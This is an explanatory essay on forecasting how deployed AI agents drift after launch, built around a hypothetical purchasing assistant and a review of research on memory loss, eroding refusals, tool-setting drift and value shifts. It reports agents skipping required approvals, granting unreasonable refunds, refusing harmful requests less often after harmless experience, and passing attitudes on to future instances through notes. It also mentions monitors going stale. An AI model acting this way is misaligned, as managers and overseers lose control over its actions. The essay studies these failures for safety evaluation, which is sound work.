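# Forecasting how a deployed AI agent will change, from compressed experiments run before launch

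## What a drift forecast is, and why it is made before launch

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, together with the tools, instructions and memory that let it act over many steps, such as reading a mailbox, searching a catalogue and placing an order. Many agents keep notes from one day to the next, and researchers are working on agents whose underlying model keeps changing while people use it. Either kind may behave differently after three months of work than it did when its developer tested it. Drift is a change in how an agent behaves on comparable tasks as it accumulates experience after launch.

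A drift forecast predicts which of a deployed agent's behaviours will change, by how much and by when. It can come from a compressed run, a laboratory experiment that puts an agent through months' worth of sessions in hours or days. At intervals the experimenters copy the agent, switch off learning in the copy and give it fixed test tasks, or probes, to measure its behaviour at that moment. A registered forecast is a prediction that the developer lodges, with a date and a fixed scoring rule, before anyone has seen the outcome. A retrospective fit is a model of drift that the developer adjusts after the deployment data have come in. Between these is the outcome-blinded forecast, which the forecasters fix before they look at the outcome data but possibly after launch. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of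 this kind for the misbehaviour rates of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

### How an agent goes on learning after launch

For years there was little drift to forecast. Developers trained a model, froze its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output), evaluated it and released it, so users got the same system that evaluators had tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that current safety testing depends on the system staying the same, which it no longer does once it learns during deployment.

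*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of such learning by where the new information ends up. Within a session, it accumulates in the context window, the text that the model takes in at once. An instruction from ten minutes ago shapes the next reply, but the effect ends with the session. At the second level, the agent writes to a memory store, meaning files or a database that it reads in later sessions, while its weights stay the same. At the deepest level, experience changes the weights themselves, or the way the agent's parts fit together. The first two levels are already common in products, but learning through changed weights was still mostly a research topic when the paper was written. One agent can combine all three.

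Let z be the agent's internal state, which consists of its notes, the current conversation and its weights. The agent's response to an input x is a random draw from a distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system z never changes, so the same request has the same distribution of possible answers in March as in January, but in a learning agent each update changes z and can change that distribution. Forecasting z directly would be hopeless, because it has an enormous number of dimensions and most of them don't correspond to any recognisable feature of behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues instead propose forecasting a "behavioural profile", a much shorter description of what the system can do and what it tends to do. A drift forecast predicts the values of one or a few entries in such a profile at a later date.

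Most present drift over weeks or months would arise at the level of storage, so it helps to see what an agent writes down. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) includes the instructions for one such system. After a successful attempt at a task, a model has to work out why the attempt succeeded and write at most three memory items, each with a title, a note on when to use it and one to three sentences of advice. The instructions forbid task-specific names and values, because the advice should carry over to future tasks. A separate prompt covers failed attempts. Long-running agents may also go through consolidation, in which the system summarises or rewrites its stored history to save space. Both steps discard detail on purpose, so a permission that one manager gave for one order could become a general rule about orders without anyone attacking the system or making an obvious mistake.

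The definition of drift excludes changes that do not come from the agent's experience, such as the jump in behaviour that may follow a new model version from the developer or a one-off retraining by a customer. Drift primarily happens to an instance, which is one running copy of an agent with its own users and accumulated memory. Two instances that start out identical can come to behave differently as they encounter different people, tasks and tool outputs. What an instance does also affects what it encounters next, because people react to it. A forecast for "the agent" is therefore usually a forecast of the average or spread across many instances.

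### A purchasing assistant with a free parameter

A company's staff use a hypothetical purchasing assistant to order supplies, and any order above a spending limit needs a manager's approval. At launch, the assistant approves over-limit orders without asking in 2% of the tasks where it should ask. Its memory store starts empty. When it asks, managers nearly always say yes, and the store slowly fills with advice such as "rush orders from regular suppliers do not need a second confirmation". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a similar loss of caution in a coding assistant that learns through updates to its weights. Most people who push back on a refusal turn out to have a legitimate reason, so the assistant comes to refuse less.

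Before launch the developer puts the assistant through a compressed run and finds that the rate of unapproved orders follows a simple curve:

rate = 2% + 4% × (1 − exp(−sessions/80))

The rate starts at 2%, climbs quickly, then flattens out below a ceiling of 6%. The 80 determines how fast it rises. After 80 sessions, the rate is roughly 4.5%, about 63% of the way from 2% to the ceiling.

Now the assistant goes into service, and twelve weeks later the developer looks at the logs. Suppose they show a rate of 3%. The laboratory curve passes through 3% at 23 sessions, so the developer can announce that twelve weeks of real use amount to 23 laboratory sessions and that the curve fits. Suppose they show 5% instead. The curve passes through 5% at 111 sessions, and it fits again. There will be a plausible story either way. Real sessions are shorter than laboratory ones, or more repetitive, or half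 of them never touch the memory store. Even an exact count of real sessions would not settle the matter, because the open question is how much laboratory experience each of them is worth. (The exchange rate between laboratory time and deployment time is the acceleration factor.)

| Rate in the logs at week 12 | Laboratory sessions that make the curve fit | Sessions per week | Rate the fitted curve implies for week 24 |
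|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | 1.9 | 3.75% |
| 4% | 55 | 4.6 | 5.0% |
| 5% | 111 | 9.2 | 5.75% |
| 5.8% | 240 | 20 | 6.0% |

Any rate from 2% up to just under 6% has a session count that fits it. A rate of 1% or 8% would require the developer to adjust the ceiling as well.

If a developer instead commits beforehand to 20 sessions a week, twelve weeks are 240 sessions and the curve gives 5.8%. A reliable measurement of 3% then means that the forecast was wrong. The developer cannot tell from the miss alone whether the laboratory curve or the conversion into weeks was at fault, but does learn that the two together do not work, which the developer who fitted the curve afterwards does not.

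The retrospective fit is still useful for forecasting later weeks. Once the developer has settled on 23 sessions for the first twelve weeks, they must expect 3.75% at week 24, as the table's last column shows. If they register that number at week 12, it is a forecast like any other, but it comes too late for the launch.

### Whether prediction counts for more than accommodation

Philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether it matters that a hypothesis comes before the data. Dellsén's *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* sets out the usual terms. A hypothesis accommodates data if its author designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without such design. William Whewell thought that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that fulfilled predictions mainly impress "the ignorant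 vulgar". John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some independent ground for it, and that the support comes from this ground, regardless of when they proposed the hypothesis.

Keynes has a point, since data can support a hypothesis built to fit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives Colin Howson's example of drawing many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and estimating the share of black tickets from the draws. The estimate comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well. In the same way, the logs support the statement that the purchasing assistant had a 3% rate in week 12, even without a registered forecast. But they hardly support the laboratory curve.

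John Worrall's work on free parameters explains the difference. The wave theory of light leaves open the wavelength of each colour. A physicist can calculate the wavelength of sodium light by shining it through two slits and measuring the fringes. The result is a more specific theory that fits the fringes, but the fringes support it only if something else already supports the wave theory. The figure of 23 sessions depends on other evidence in the same way. A 3% rate indicates how fast real use moves along the laboratory curve if there are other reasons to trust that curve, but the rate is not itself a reason to trust it.

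Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the trouble to overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of a data set along with its pattern. "Accommodation is easy", they write, in a passage that Votsis, in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, quotes: after the fact, someone can always find a hypothesis that fits. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it includes no guard against this. One such guard is the Akaike score, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

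score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, so an extra parameter is justified only if it improves the fit enough. The purchasing assistant is close to the worst case. With one deployment figure and one adjustable conversion rate, the curve can fit any figure in its range perfectly, so a perfect fit provides no information.

Their example has two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny builds a theory on the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on everything. If both propose the same theory, or if a reader can calculate both Akaike scores, Penny's successful prediction gives no further reason to prefer her theory. But when the reader does not know what the theories are or how the scientists arrived at them, her success is evidence that she did not overfit. An outsider who reads that a developer's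 drift model "matches deployment" will often be in this position, unable to tell how many conversion rates, ceilings and starting points the developer tried.

This is a form of weak predictivism, the view that successful prediction matters as a symptom of something else that is good about a theory or method. Strong predictivism holds that prediction is better in itself, but it has few defenders and the case for registered forecasts does not depend on it. In Patrick Maher's version of the weak view, successful prediction is evidence of a reliable method. He imagines one person who correctly predicts 99 coin tosses and then predicts the hundredth, and another who watches the 99 tosses, recites the results and then predicts the hundredth. Most people would bet with the first person, because 99 lucky guesses are far less likely than a reliable method that the audience cannot see. Marc Lange changed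 the example so that the tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Most of the first person's advantage then disappears, because everyone can see the pattern. Similarly, the date on a drift forecast matters most when outsiders cannot see how the forecast was made. It would matter less if the developer published the curve, the logs and every version of the analysis.

In practice, scientists seem to share the intuition that predicting a result supports a theory more than explaining it afterwards. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a researcher who lies that she predicted a result when she had only fitted her theory to it afterwards. Her conduct looks like fraud, and the natural explanation is that she claims more support for her theory than she has.

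Dellsén sees an advantage in accommodation, where a hypothesis is built around existing data. Someone who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to manipulate the data until the prediction comes true, whereas someone who accommodates existing data has no such motive. So learning that a hypothesis accommodated its data is a reason to trust the data more. Similarly, a developer who has registered a forecast of 5.8% and also decides which approvals count as "without asking" could use the many borderline cases to steer the total. This is a reason to fix the counting rule in advance or let somebody else count, but it does not make the retrospective fit any more informative about the curve.

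### The case from psychology

Psychology faced the same question after Daryl Bem published a series of experiments in a leading journal that appeared to show that people can sense the future. Critics blamed practices such as running many analyses, selecting data and forming the hypothesis after seeing the results. But *Study preregistration* recounts that Bem's methods resembled those of much mainstream work, which might therefore be equally unreliable. One remedy was pre-registration, in which researchers post their analysis plan to an independent registry before they see the outcomes.

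*The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) bases its argument on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. Even honest people are subject to it. A researcher who predicts that a treatment "will improve health" might measure five outcomes, find that one improved, and conclude that this was the relevant one all along. A developer who predicts "some loosening of approval habits" and then tracks twenty behaviours can make the same mistake. Choosing a test after seeing the data also makes its p-value uninterpretable. A p-value is the usual measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no effect, and interpreting it requires knowing how many tests the researcher ran or would have run had the data looked different. Nobody can reconstruct that number once the data have guided the choice of test.

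Nosek and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical case for pre-registration was stronger than the evidence. They cite a sample of clinical trials in which the share of positive results fell sharply after registration of the main outcome became compulsory, but they say that experiments establishing the benefit were still lacking. Pre-registration also doesn't make people report everything. In one sample of pre-registered studies, 40% of the published papers left out at least one experimental condition and 70% left out at least one outcome variable. Readers could discover these omissions only because the studies had been registered. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* (Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) covered 355 researchers, 299 of whom had pre-registered work of their own. Most thought that pre-registration improved their projects, but the paper also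 reports that it made more work.

Psychologists use "preregistration" for two commitments, and a drift forecast needs both. Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, points out that registering a prediction makes a theory falsifiable, while registering an analysis plan limits false positives. A developer who registers a forecast of 5.8% without saying which orders count, from which instances and in which week, has made only the first commitment and can later choose the data that make the forecast look correct.

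### When a test on old logs is good enough

The data used to test a forecast can already exist, as long as they have not influenced the forecast. Nosek and colleagues accept pre-registration on existing data if nobody has observed them. For large data sets, they recommend splitting the data, exploring one part freely and sealing the other, then writing down the predictions before opening the sealed part. The hypotheses that came out of the exploration are real predictions about the sealed part.

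Suppose the purchasing assistant has already been in use for a year and its developer wants to know whether compressed runs can predict drift. The developer could seal the logs of half the customers, use the other half to work out how many laboratory sessions correspond to a week of use, and then forecast the drift in the sealed half once. This is a sound test of the method, and it takes days instead of the months a prospective test needs. It also meets Hitchcock and Sober's condition, because a conversion rate that fitted only chance features of the first half would predict the second half badly.

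The analyst must stay blind to what the sealed logs contain. Nosek and colleagues suggest asking who has observed the data and who has learned of any findings from them. An analyst who has seen a dashboard with the overall rate of unapproved orders is no longer blind, even if the individual logs remain closed. Related data can also reveal what is in the sealed logs. A random split by session could put Monday's session from one instance in the open half and Tuesday's in the sealed half, although both draw on the same memory store. The split should therefore run between customers. A leak peculiar to this field can occur if a language model plays the users in the compressed run, because its training data may include the sealed logs.

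Earthquake forecasting shows the risk of testing forecasts in hindsight. Several apparent successes relied on a rise in released strain before large earthquakes, but the researchers had measured that rise in regions they drew around the epicentres of the earthquakes they were "forecasting". Seismologists now run a permanent system for testing forecasts against future earthquakes, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, which also runs retrospective tests. According to the *Preface to the Focus Section* (2018), it was evaluating more than 400 models and model versions at four testing centres, all with standard statistical tests and authoritative data.

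Sealed logs also need to come from an agent that learns in much the same way as the new one. If the new assistant consolidates its memory differently, or updates its weights where the old one only kept notes, successfully forecasting the old assistant's drift is weak evidence that the method will work on the new one. For a new kind of agent, no such logs exist.

### Why monitoring does not replace the forecast

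The deployed assistant leaves records, so the developer can count unapproved orders every week and step in when the count rises. That count is better evidence about real orders than any laboratory curve. A sceptic who accepts the argument so far might still ask why anyone should forecast changes they can observe directly.

For some agents the sceptic is right. Suppose each instance handles 20 sessions and ten over-limit orders a week, and the laboratory curve holds. With a thousand instances, the first week brings about 246 unapproved orders, compared with 200 at a steady 2% rate, and chance would rarely produce a gap that wide. The developer notices within days, deletes the offending notes from the memory stores and has lost little. With ten instances, however, it takes about a month for the total to begin to look suspicious, at roughly 14 unapproved orders instead of the expected 8. If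 the behaviour is rarer and more harmful than an unapproved order for printer paper, monitoring still can't detect it until it has happened.

But on launch day there are no logs yet, and the developer has to decide whether to release the assistant, to how many customers, with what hard limits on spending, and whether to wipe its memory every month. A developer who makes these choices without a drift forecast is in effect forecasting that nothing will change. Monitoring also measures only an agent's current behavior, and a rate of 3.6% after two weeks might later rise to 6% or to 30%. The laboratory curve predicts 3.6% at that point, so a developer with a forecast could accept that rate but treat 6% in the same week as a reason to stop. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that monitors become outdated. Developers calibrate them on the released version of a system, so the monitors may later raise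 false alarms about things the system has since learned to handle, or miss failures that did not exist at release.

How much this matters depends on how hard the changes are to undo. A bad note in a memory store is easy to delete once someone has found it, but memory can still be hard to correct because old notes influence which notes the agent retrieves and can reinforce themselves. Changed weights are harder to fix. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing a harmful pattern from them to brain surgery and says that nobody knows how to do it reliably. The developer can restore an earlier copy of the model, but then loses anything useful the model has learned since. Rolling back the agent also doesn't reverse actions it has already taken, such as placing an order that a supplier has since shipped.

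The strongest objection is that the forecasts may be unreliable, and Pacchiardi and colleagues take it seriously. Tiny differences in a learning agent's early experience might grow, as they do in weather, until its behaviour can't be predicted beyond some horizon, however well one understands how the agent updates. If that horizon is three weeks, a twelve-week forecast is worthless, and the developer has to fall back on monitoring, a smaller launch or an agent that learns less. The researchers regard the severity of the problem as an empirical question about each system. A single pair of nearly identical runs that diverge can demonstrate the problem, but no number of laboratory runs that stay close together can rule it out for situations that only real users will create.

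## Choosing which changes to forecast

A deployed agent does thousands of things that could change, and a developer can forecast only a few of them. The purchasing assistant's developer chose the rate at which the assistant approves over-limit orders without asking. This is a good choice for three reasons, which apply to other agents too. First, there is a known way the rate could rise, as the memory store fills with advice that favours going ahead. Second, the developer can record the same event, an over-limit order that no manager approved, in both the laboratory and the live system. Third, the forecast can affect launch decisions, since a developer who expects a rate of 6% may want a hard spending cap that would be unnecessary at 2%.

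Many candidates fail one of these tests. The assistant may grow curt with suppliers, but that would be unlikely to delay a launch. It may come to have less regard for company policy, which would matter a great deal, but order logs don't record regard. Other behaviours are easy to count in the laboratory but rarely occur in deployment. An evaluator can put hundreds of harmful requests to an agent in an afternoon, while an office purchasing assistant might receive two a year. Its logs would then look much the same whether it refuses 99% of such requests or 54%. The developer could still forecast the refusal rate, but would have to score the forecast by probing copies of live instances.

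The evaluator should choose which behaviours to forecast before seeing which ones changed in the compressed run. The behaviour that changed most probably did so partly by chance, so a forecast that extrapolates from it will tend to overshoot. The evaluator should also include one or two behaviours that the suspected mechanism should leave unchanged. If these change too, the mechanism is not the whole explanation.

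*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent might change: semantic drift, in which repeated summarising distorts facts, and procedural drift, in which the agent reinforces poor ways of working. The paper proposes a framework and reports no experiments, but other researchers have measured losses from both kinds of drift, and one experiment has tested for a change in values.

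### Loss of accuracy

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark that measures how an agent's memory deteriorates while its weights stay fixed. A program generates an invented user's conversation history, 50 or 200 sessions long, and plants facts in it, such as a library membership number. At checkpoints the researchers freeze the memory store and ask the agent for those facts, and a fixed rule compares each reply with an answer key. They tested ten memory designs in six kinds of assistant, with six OpenAI and Anthropic models, in more than 400 runs. The scoring separates four causes of memory loss.

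Some designs lose facts by rewriting them. One keeps the latest session word for word and summarizes everything older. With OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, it had lost 97% of the planted facts by session 50. A notebook that the model edits itself lost 9% with the same model and 76% with the older gpt-4o-mini. The summary had only about 2% as many words as the text it replaced, so a product that allowed longer summaries would presumably lose less.

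Designs that store every exchange lost nothing this way, but they suffered from crowding. With gpt-6-luna, the accuracy of the simplest design, which searches the raw history for relevant passages, fell by 37 percentage points between session 8 and session 50, to 62%. The right library number was still in the store, but so were the numbers of the user's uncle and cousin. With gpt-4o-mini, the agent seldom said it did not know (the prompt discouraged this) and increasingly gave somebody else's value in a well-formed answer. A developer who searches the logs for "I don't know" would miss most of this kind of decline.

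Facts that change cause another kind of error, in which the agent answers with an old value. At session 50 this happened for between 4% and 87% of the revised facts, depending on the memory design and the model. In the 200-session runs with the simple search design and gpt-6-luna, the agent gave the current value 96% of the time after ten versions, 53% after twenty and 32% after thirty, while accuracy on facts that had never changed stayed at 96% or better. Accuracy drops once a fact has more versions than one search returns, so an evaluator can estimate from the design how many versions the agent can handle. A supplier's weekly price will reach that number soon, but a spending limit that changes twice a year won't. Questions about the history of a value are harder still. Even with the whole history in view, the model counted the versions correctly 92% of the time after six versions and only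 6% of the time after thirty.

Maintenance can also damage a memory. At session 30 the researchers replaced the model that writes the memory, and compared the result with a run without the replacement. Stores that keep every exchange barely changed. In the design that folds old sessions into a summary, Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced the older Claude Haiku 4.5, and by session 50 the share of early facts still in memory was 64 points lower than without the replacement. A newer model helped in another case, where gpt-4o-mini's notebook kept 21 points more of its facts after gpt-6-luna took over. A model replacement does not count as drift, but its effect can be large enough to hide the drift, so a forecast should state whether it still applies if the model changes before the scoring date.

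Losses of accuracy are the best-measured changes an evaluator can forecast. Scoring them needs no human judgement, and how a memory store works largely determines which losses to expect. The percentages do not carry over to a product, because the histories are synthetic and the 50-session ones contain as much competing material as the 200-session ones. Results also varied a lot between invented users, with a standard deviation of 15 points around gpt-6-luna's 37-point drop. Most probes were direct questions, such as who the user's current nutritionist is. When Zhu and colleagues instead asked the agent to draft an email to the nutritionist, which requires the same fact, accuracy was lower across the systems they tested. Real users mostly ask for work, so the rate to forecast is how often finished tasks contain wrong details.

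### Loss of rules

An agent can remember every fact correctly and still stop following a rule about what it must refuse or what needs permission. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether ordinary experience has this effect. They had a coding agent, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through three rounds of software problems and distil strategies from them, then asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the strategies to 54.4% with them. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the agent carried out, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, about a quarter of the requests ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack, so it matters which rate a developer forecasts. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references brought the refusal rate back up to 66.9%.

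An agent can also learn a harmful shortcut from its memory. The researchers wrote the memories themselves for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, so that an action that had been rated well in the past was wrong for the current request. In one case, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without the memories, but with them the average unsafe rate was 71.8%.

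*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the earlier paper, repeated this test on 11 newer models, and ten became less safe. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 100% unsafe in customer service but stayed at 0% in finance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% throughout. Each percentage is based on about ten cases. A more serious limitation is that researchers wrote the memories, so the test measures how an agent behaves once it has picked up a bad lesson, but not how often it would pick one up, which a forecast also needs.

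*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to ordinary use. Agents based on seven models completed only harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and stored what they had learned. Attack success then rose in all 21 combinations of model and safety benchmark, by between 2 and 14 points. Even for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had withstood the hand-written memories, it rose from 17% to 23% on a benchmark for browser agents. Most of the failures the researchers inspected came from notes with advice on how to get things done but none on when to stop. To test whether longer prompts were the cause, they replaced the retrieved notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's attack success rate on the browser benchmark was 37% at the start, 51% with the notes and 38% with the extra instructions.

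Most of the increase came early, and the rates then levelled off. In the longest run, the attack success rate of an agent based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rose from about 52% to just over 55% over more than 800 steps of harmless web tasks. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a continuing decline in safety, but it is a single run of one model, and the web part of the benchmark has only 657 cases, so chance could move a reading by about two points. The run is decent evidence that safety did not recover by itself, but weaker evidence that it kept getting worse. If other agents follow the same pattern, much of their drift will occur soon after launch, and the level at which it settles will matter more to the developer than how fast it changes afterwards.

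The mix of experiences also matters. When the agents also stored memories of refusing harmful tasks, attack success rose much less, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks. A developer who forecasts unapproved orders should therefore also forecast needless requests for approval, because otherwise an assistant that asks before every small purchase would look like a success.

Drift can even make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. During that time, the agents could rewrite their own core instructions. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid commands in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often against every model, and the largest drop in the success rate was from 53% to 33%. About a third of Moltbook's most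 popular posts discussed safety, which may explain the result.

Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that harmless experience tends to weaken an agent's rules. The effect ranged from nothing to 100 points across models and tests, so the experiments are a poor guide to its size in any particular agent. The developer has to measure it in a compressed run of that agent.

### Changes in tool use

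Each time an agent calls a tool, it chooses settings, such as how thoroughly to check a file or whether to wait for approval. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that a user's personal preferences can change these settings in work tasks. In one example, the memory that a user likes to skim novels leads an agent to choose "quick" validation before it merges a large product catalogue. They gave eight models 105 such scenarios, once with memories that expressed a bias and once with neutral ones. The biased memories moved between 38% and 83% of the critical settings to a worse value, compared with 5% to 12% for the neutral memories. One group of scenarios concerned the removal of approval steps, which is also the purchasing assistant's problem.

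These are deliberate worst cases. A language model revised each scenario over four attempts to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible. The researchers then swapped memories between scenarios, so their wording no longer matched the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect, and GPT-5.4 showed 41%. The effect therefore does not require matching words, but it would probably be smaller in ordinary use than in the headline figures.

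Tool settings are good candidates for forecasting because the log can record the exact value the agent chose. An evaluator can also find them by reading the agent's list of tools. Dabas and colleagues built a scanner that flags settings whose options line up with a personal preference, such as a choice between "private" and "public", which lines up with how relaxed someone is about risk. It flagged 608 of 6,062 real tools. The researchers tried to cause a harmful change in 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones.

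Agents that write their own tools bring a further risk, because they may reuse a tool where it is unsafe. Shao and colleagues had agents build a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and then gave them a similar job with a security trap in it. Averaged over eight models, 65.5% of the 25 cases ended unsafely. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test, the rates for newer models ranged from 24% to 56%. A log shows whether an agent reused a tool, but someone has to judge whether the reuse was safe.

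### Change in values

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Hall and Nguyen, 2026) tested whether working conditions change the political attitudes that agents express. In 3,680 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro played "Worker C" in a four-person team and summarised a technical document. A manager quickly accepted the work of half the agents, but rejected adequate work from the rest five or six times without explaining what was wrong. Each agent then answered a survey on a scale from 1 to 7.

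*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* reports that repeated rejections made agents more likely to question the legitimacy of the system. The shift was about 2% to 5% of the scale. Unequal pay and a rude manager had no large effect. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote a note for a future instance that would work in a different setting. New instances that read the notes and did the easy version of the job still expressed the shifted attitudes on average. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions.

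Agents also leave each other such notes outside experiments. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents work together and leave lessons, handoff notes and poems for later versions of themselves. But the evidence for a lasting change in values is thin. The experiment measured survey answers, which the researchers acknowledge may be role-play, and some of the agents' writing showed that they suspected a test. The experiment also did not show that agents whose answers shifted do their jobs differently. A developer who worries about values should forecast an action that a change in values would cause, such as skipping approvals after a series of rejected orders.

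### Gradual and event-driven drift

Zhu and colleagues separate losses that build up with use, such as crowding, from losses that a particular event sets off, such as a changed fact or a new model. The same distinction applies to rules. When Shao and colleagues let models change their own weights by retraining on problems they had generated, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. A customer-service agent that only stored memories was stable for 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

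Averaging over many facts and users can hide such jumps in a smooth curve. In one AgingBench run, each rewrite moved a user's favourite cosmetics brand closer to the end of a growing summary, until the word limit cut it off. In another, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five.

This affects how a developer should read the purchasing assistant's curve. Suppose that no instance drifts gradually. Instead, in each session an instance has a chance h of meeting an event that makes it jump for good from a 2% rate of unapproved orders to 6%. After n sessions, the share of instances that have jumped is

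1 − (1 − h)ⁿ ≈ 1 − exp(−hn)

With h = 1/80, the average rate follows the laboratory curve. But after 80 sessions, gradual drift would put every instance near the average of 4.5%, while jumps would put 63% of the instances at 6% and leave the rest at 2%. With jumps, the developer can look for the affected instances and reset them. The forecast should therefore cover the spread between instances as well as the average.

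Jumps are also harder to forecast, because each run provides little information about how often they occur. If the chance per round is constant, a single collapse after about 60 rounds is compatible with anything from one such event in 16 rounds to one in more than 2,000. A developer can narrow this range with many parallel runs. Even then, the rate in service depends on how often real customers ask for unreasonable refunds and reward the agent for granting them. A conditional forecast is often easier, because it predicts what an instance will do after such an event without estimating how many instances will encounter one.

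The table applies all this to an agent like the purchasing assistant.

| Mechanism | Rate to observe | Gradual or sudden | How forecastable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting drops details | Missing or wrong details in finished orders | Gradual on average, sudden for a single fact | Well, once the memory design and word budget are final |
| Similar memories crowd out the right one | Orders with another customer's or supplier's details | Gradual | Well, if the developer can estimate how many similar entries will build up |
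| Old values persist | Orders that use an outdated price or limit | Steep after a threshold | Well for the threshold, less well for when users will reach it |
| Maintenance | Change in errors after a model or memory replacement | Sudden, in all affected instances at once | Well, if the developer rehearses the change and controls its date |
| Notes favour acting over stopping | Unapproved orders, along with needless requests for approval | Early rise, then a plateau | Direction fairly well, size only from the agent's own compressed run |
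| A rewarded shortcut becomes a habit | Share of instances that repeat the shortcut | Sudden in each instance | Poorly, except as a conditional forecast |
| Preferences leak into tool settings | Share of tool calls with a riskier setting | Probably sudden, once the preference is in the store | Moderately, since the log is exact but published rates are worst cases |
| The agent reuses an unsafe tool of its own | Share of reuses that fail a security review | Sudden, at the first sensitive task | Moderately, if reviewers can check the tools |
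| Notes pass on attitudes | None in ordinary logs | Unknown | Not yet |

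## Designing the compressed run

A compressed run begins with a copy of the agent as it will launch. The evaluator gives the copy simulated users and tools, and moves a simulated clock forward while the agent works and its memory fills. At set points, the evaluator pauses the run and probes a duplicate of the agent. Some runs include maintenance, such as a change of model. To separate drift from noise, the evaluator repeats the run many times with different random choices, and runs a second group of agents whose memory it keeps wiping.

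### Copying the agent

The copy needs the exact model version, instructions, tool descriptions and memory software, including its word limits and consolidation schedule. Less obvious parts matter too. Williams and colleagues generated replies through a different software pipeline from the live product's, and they suspect this caused the main mismatch between their simulation and real ChatGPT traffic.

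Thousands of sessions are expensive, but running them on a smaller model from the same family would forecast the drift of a different agent. In AgingBench, how much an agent forgot with a given memory design depended heavily on the model. It is safer to use cheaper models to play the users, although that choice also affects the results.

### Scripted, replayed and reactive users

A scripted user sends prewritten messages whatever the agent does. Scripts take few resources to run, and because every run receives the same messages, any difference between runs comes from the agent. They work well for testing memory, such as whether the agent still knows a supplier's current price, but are a poor way to study the purchasing assistant's approval habits, which depend on how managers respond. For example, if the assistant has stopped asking for approval, a scripted "yes, go ahead" no longer makes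 sense.

Replayed users are more realistic. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, kept everything up to one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply, so the wording and mix of requests are real. But the replay has to stop after one reply, because the user's next message answered the old model. The researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were estimating how often a fixed model misbehaves. Drift builds on the consequences of the agent's own actions, which a single reply leaves out.

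Logs also contain nothing about things the old agent never did. Andon Labs, a testing company that Petersson co-founded, has an AI agent managing a café in Stockholm (Petersson, 2026, *Vending-Bench*). When asked to justify the opening hours, the agent concluded that they were ideal because there were no sales outside them. A developer could make the same mistake with the logs of an assistant that always asked for approval, since those logs cannot show how managers react when it acts without asking.

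A language model can play each manager, with a role, a budget and a memory of earlier dealings, so that the simulated managers react to what the assistant does. If the assistant skips an approval and the manager doesn't complain, the assistant may write a note that approvals are unnecessary, and the evaluator can watch the habit form. The forecast then depends on an assumption about how much managers tolerate. If the developer has logs of real requests, it can reuse those requests and set the simulated managers' rates of approval and complaint to match the logs. Without logs, it makes sense to try several rates and report how much the forecast changes.

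### Tools and the clock

Real tools give real responses, but an unreleased agent could use them to place real orders or leak real data, which are among the harms the run should predict. Simulated tools are safe but may be unconvincing. Williams and colleagues worked on this problem with coding agents that OpenAI's staff use. They had a language model write what each tool would have returned, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services.

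In a test of the simulator, a judge built on GPT-5.4 read the same conversation with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulator had no aids, and in 49.5% when it had all four. Guessing would give 50%, so with all four aids the judge could barely tell simulated endings from real ones.

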